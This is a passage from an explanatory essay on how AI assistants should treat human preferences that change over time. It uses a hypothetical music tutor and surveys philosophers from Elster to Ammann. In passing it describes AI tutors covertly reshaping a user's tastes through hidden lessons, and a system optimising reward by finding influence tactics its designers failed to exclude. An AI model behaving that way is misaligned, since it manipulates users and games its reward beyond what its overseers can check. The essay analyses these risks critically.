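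A developer could test this by restoring the missing options and seeing whether the preference persists. The test isn't conclusive, because a habit can outlast the conditions that produced it, but few of the other proposals include a test.

Elster's idea matters most where people have had few options for a long time. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars, who argue that unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, care and obedience. An assistant that learns such preferences from behaviour and satisfies them would help keep the inequality in place.

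Even so, adaptation is often sensible. Someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love wheelchair basketball has adapted to a narrower set of options, and it would be insulting to tell them this preference doesn't count. The test also misses the hidden lessons, because Hana could have kept playing pop songs throughout.

### Wanting to want something else

People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and wish they didn't. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made such second-order desires central to his account of free will. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George applied the idea to markets. Buying a snack shows that a person wants it but not whether they want to want it, and sellers respond only to the purchase. George argued that markets therefore tend to leave people with desires they would rather not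 have.

Clicks and ratings have the same limitation. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued in 2022 that to prevent recommenders from manipulating users, designers must consider which preferences users want to have, since some users want the change that a recommender causes.

Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. He would like to be slightly less serious, and knows that spending time with his friend Gail would make him so. His wish is a reason to see more of her. But Pettigrew does not think such wishes should always decide the matter, because they would then override everything else that Giang values.

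An agent can also change a person's second-order preferences first, and then change their tastes to match. The tutor might make Hana ashamed of her pop songs and then, at her request, help her grow out of them. Relying on what she wanted before the tutor had any influence would prevent this, but it would also bind her to a view she held at fourteen. Many people also have no view about which tastes they ought to have. If changing people's preferences were legitimate only when they had asked for it, most school teaching would be illegitimate.

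### How the change came about

The philosopher Nora Ammann judges a preference change by the process that produces it instead of by its result. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (Ammann, 2023) argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. An agent that locks in someone's initial preferences prevents legitimate changes, as does an assistant that holds its user back by relying on an out-of-date record of their preferences.

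Ammann provisionally judges whether a preference change is legitimate by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In one of her examples, which she considers legitimate, a man finds jazz boring but suspects that there is something in it, so he keeps listening until he loves it. He has what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a *proleptic* reason, one that rests on a value he can glimpse but not yet fully appreciate. Ammann considers the change illegitimate when a woman's cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. She places a third case somewhere in between, in which a person sees so many jazz videos through a recommender that they become obsessed.

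Requested lessons easily pass this test, but hidden lessons fail because Hana cannot redirect a process she doesn't know about. The limited library is harder to judge. She knows what she is playing and could stop, unless her parents have paid for the year and insist that she continue.

The test has an advantage over weighted ratings because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether Bartók is better than pop or whether one Hana's 8 means the same as another's. But a child has little control over her own education, and much of it is still legitimate. Ammann recognises this gap and proposes checking the account against cases from parenting and teaching. Alice's case is also a problem, because she exercised control over her life by giving up the ability to change course when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests.

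A person can also change their own preferences for the worse. Suppose Bob has an inkling that conspiracy theories contain a hidden truth and reads about them for months, though he could stop whenever he liked. He passes Ammann's test, just like the man who taught himself to love jazz. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on factual errors would count against an agent that helped Bob, which suggests that a test of how preferences change needs some condition about truth as well as control.

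### Asking a better-informed self

The selves considered so far are all limited, so another option is to appeal to one who isn't. Firth proposed an all-knowing ideal observer to settle moral questions, and in 1986 Peter Railton adapted the idea to a single person's good. In Railton's version, what is good for Hana is what a fully informed Hana would want her actual self to want. This avoids a problem with copying the informed Hana's own preferences. She may have heard so much music that pop songs and quartets both bore her, but she could still recognise that quartets would be good for a fourteen-year-old.

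Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, appeals to the better-informed wishes of humanity as a whole. An AI would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

Nobody can consult Hana's fully informed self, so a system that claimed to do so would be consulting its own model of her, and she would have no way to correct it. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati also questioned whether one person could be fully informed. To know what it is like to love only pop and to love only Bartók, Hana would have to live both lives. Living one first would change how she experienced the other, so the order might matter. If different orders produced different informed selves, somebody would have to choose between them, which is the problem the informed self was supposed to solve.

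Parfit makes a point that limits when an appeal to someone's wiser future self can justify overriding their current preferences. If a person expects to grow wiser, predicts a particular change of mind, and thinks the later view is better justified, they have in effect already changed their mind. A tutor that can convince Hana that a wiser Hana would love quartets therefore has little need to override her, and if it cannot convince her, its claim about what a wiser Hana would love is only its own opinion.

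### Whether preferences are the right target

Each test depends on what someone prefers at some time and under some conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that this is the wrong foundation, because preferences leave out much of what people mean when they call something kind or dishonest, and a single utility scale hides values that have no common measure. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards appropriate to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help agree on those standards.

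For Hana, the relevant role is a music teacher's. Good teachers broaden their pupils' tastes openly and for the pupils' benefit. This standard rules out the hidden lessons without anyone having to weigh Hana's earlier preferences against her later ones. It also suggests that the tutor with the limited library should say what is missing from it.

Roles give less guidance when they are new. People have had centuries to work out what a teacher may do, but companion chatbots have no settled role yet. The people who negotiate standards for these chatbots also have changing preferences, and some of them will already have spent years talking to one, which may influence the standards they prefer.

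Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider preferences relevant to alignment but deny that alignment means satisfying them. They want designers to govern how preferences form. They note that societies already shape preferences on purpose, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns, and argue that a system that structures people's choices is never neutral. If so, an agent cannot avoid the question of which preference changes are legitimate by leaving people as they are. But Kanwal and Tran's proposal still requires someone to decide which ways of forming preferences are good.

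Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive theory of what is best for a person who changes, but are cautiously optimistic about doing without one. People often help each other in ways both sides find acceptable, even though they couldn't say what would have been optimal. Societies also manage with voting, despite proofs that no method of combining people's preferences meets every reasonable condition.

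The comparison with human helpers is encouraging, but they work under limits that an AI system may not share. A music teacher has a few dozen pupils, hears from their parents and usually has no detailed record of what makes each pupil give in. A system trained on millions of conversations will find any way of influencing people that raises its reward and that its designers' definition of "acceptable" fails to exclude. An approximate standard is therefore safer for an agent that doesn't optimise hard against it, or for one whose users and overseers can still notice and reverse its effects.
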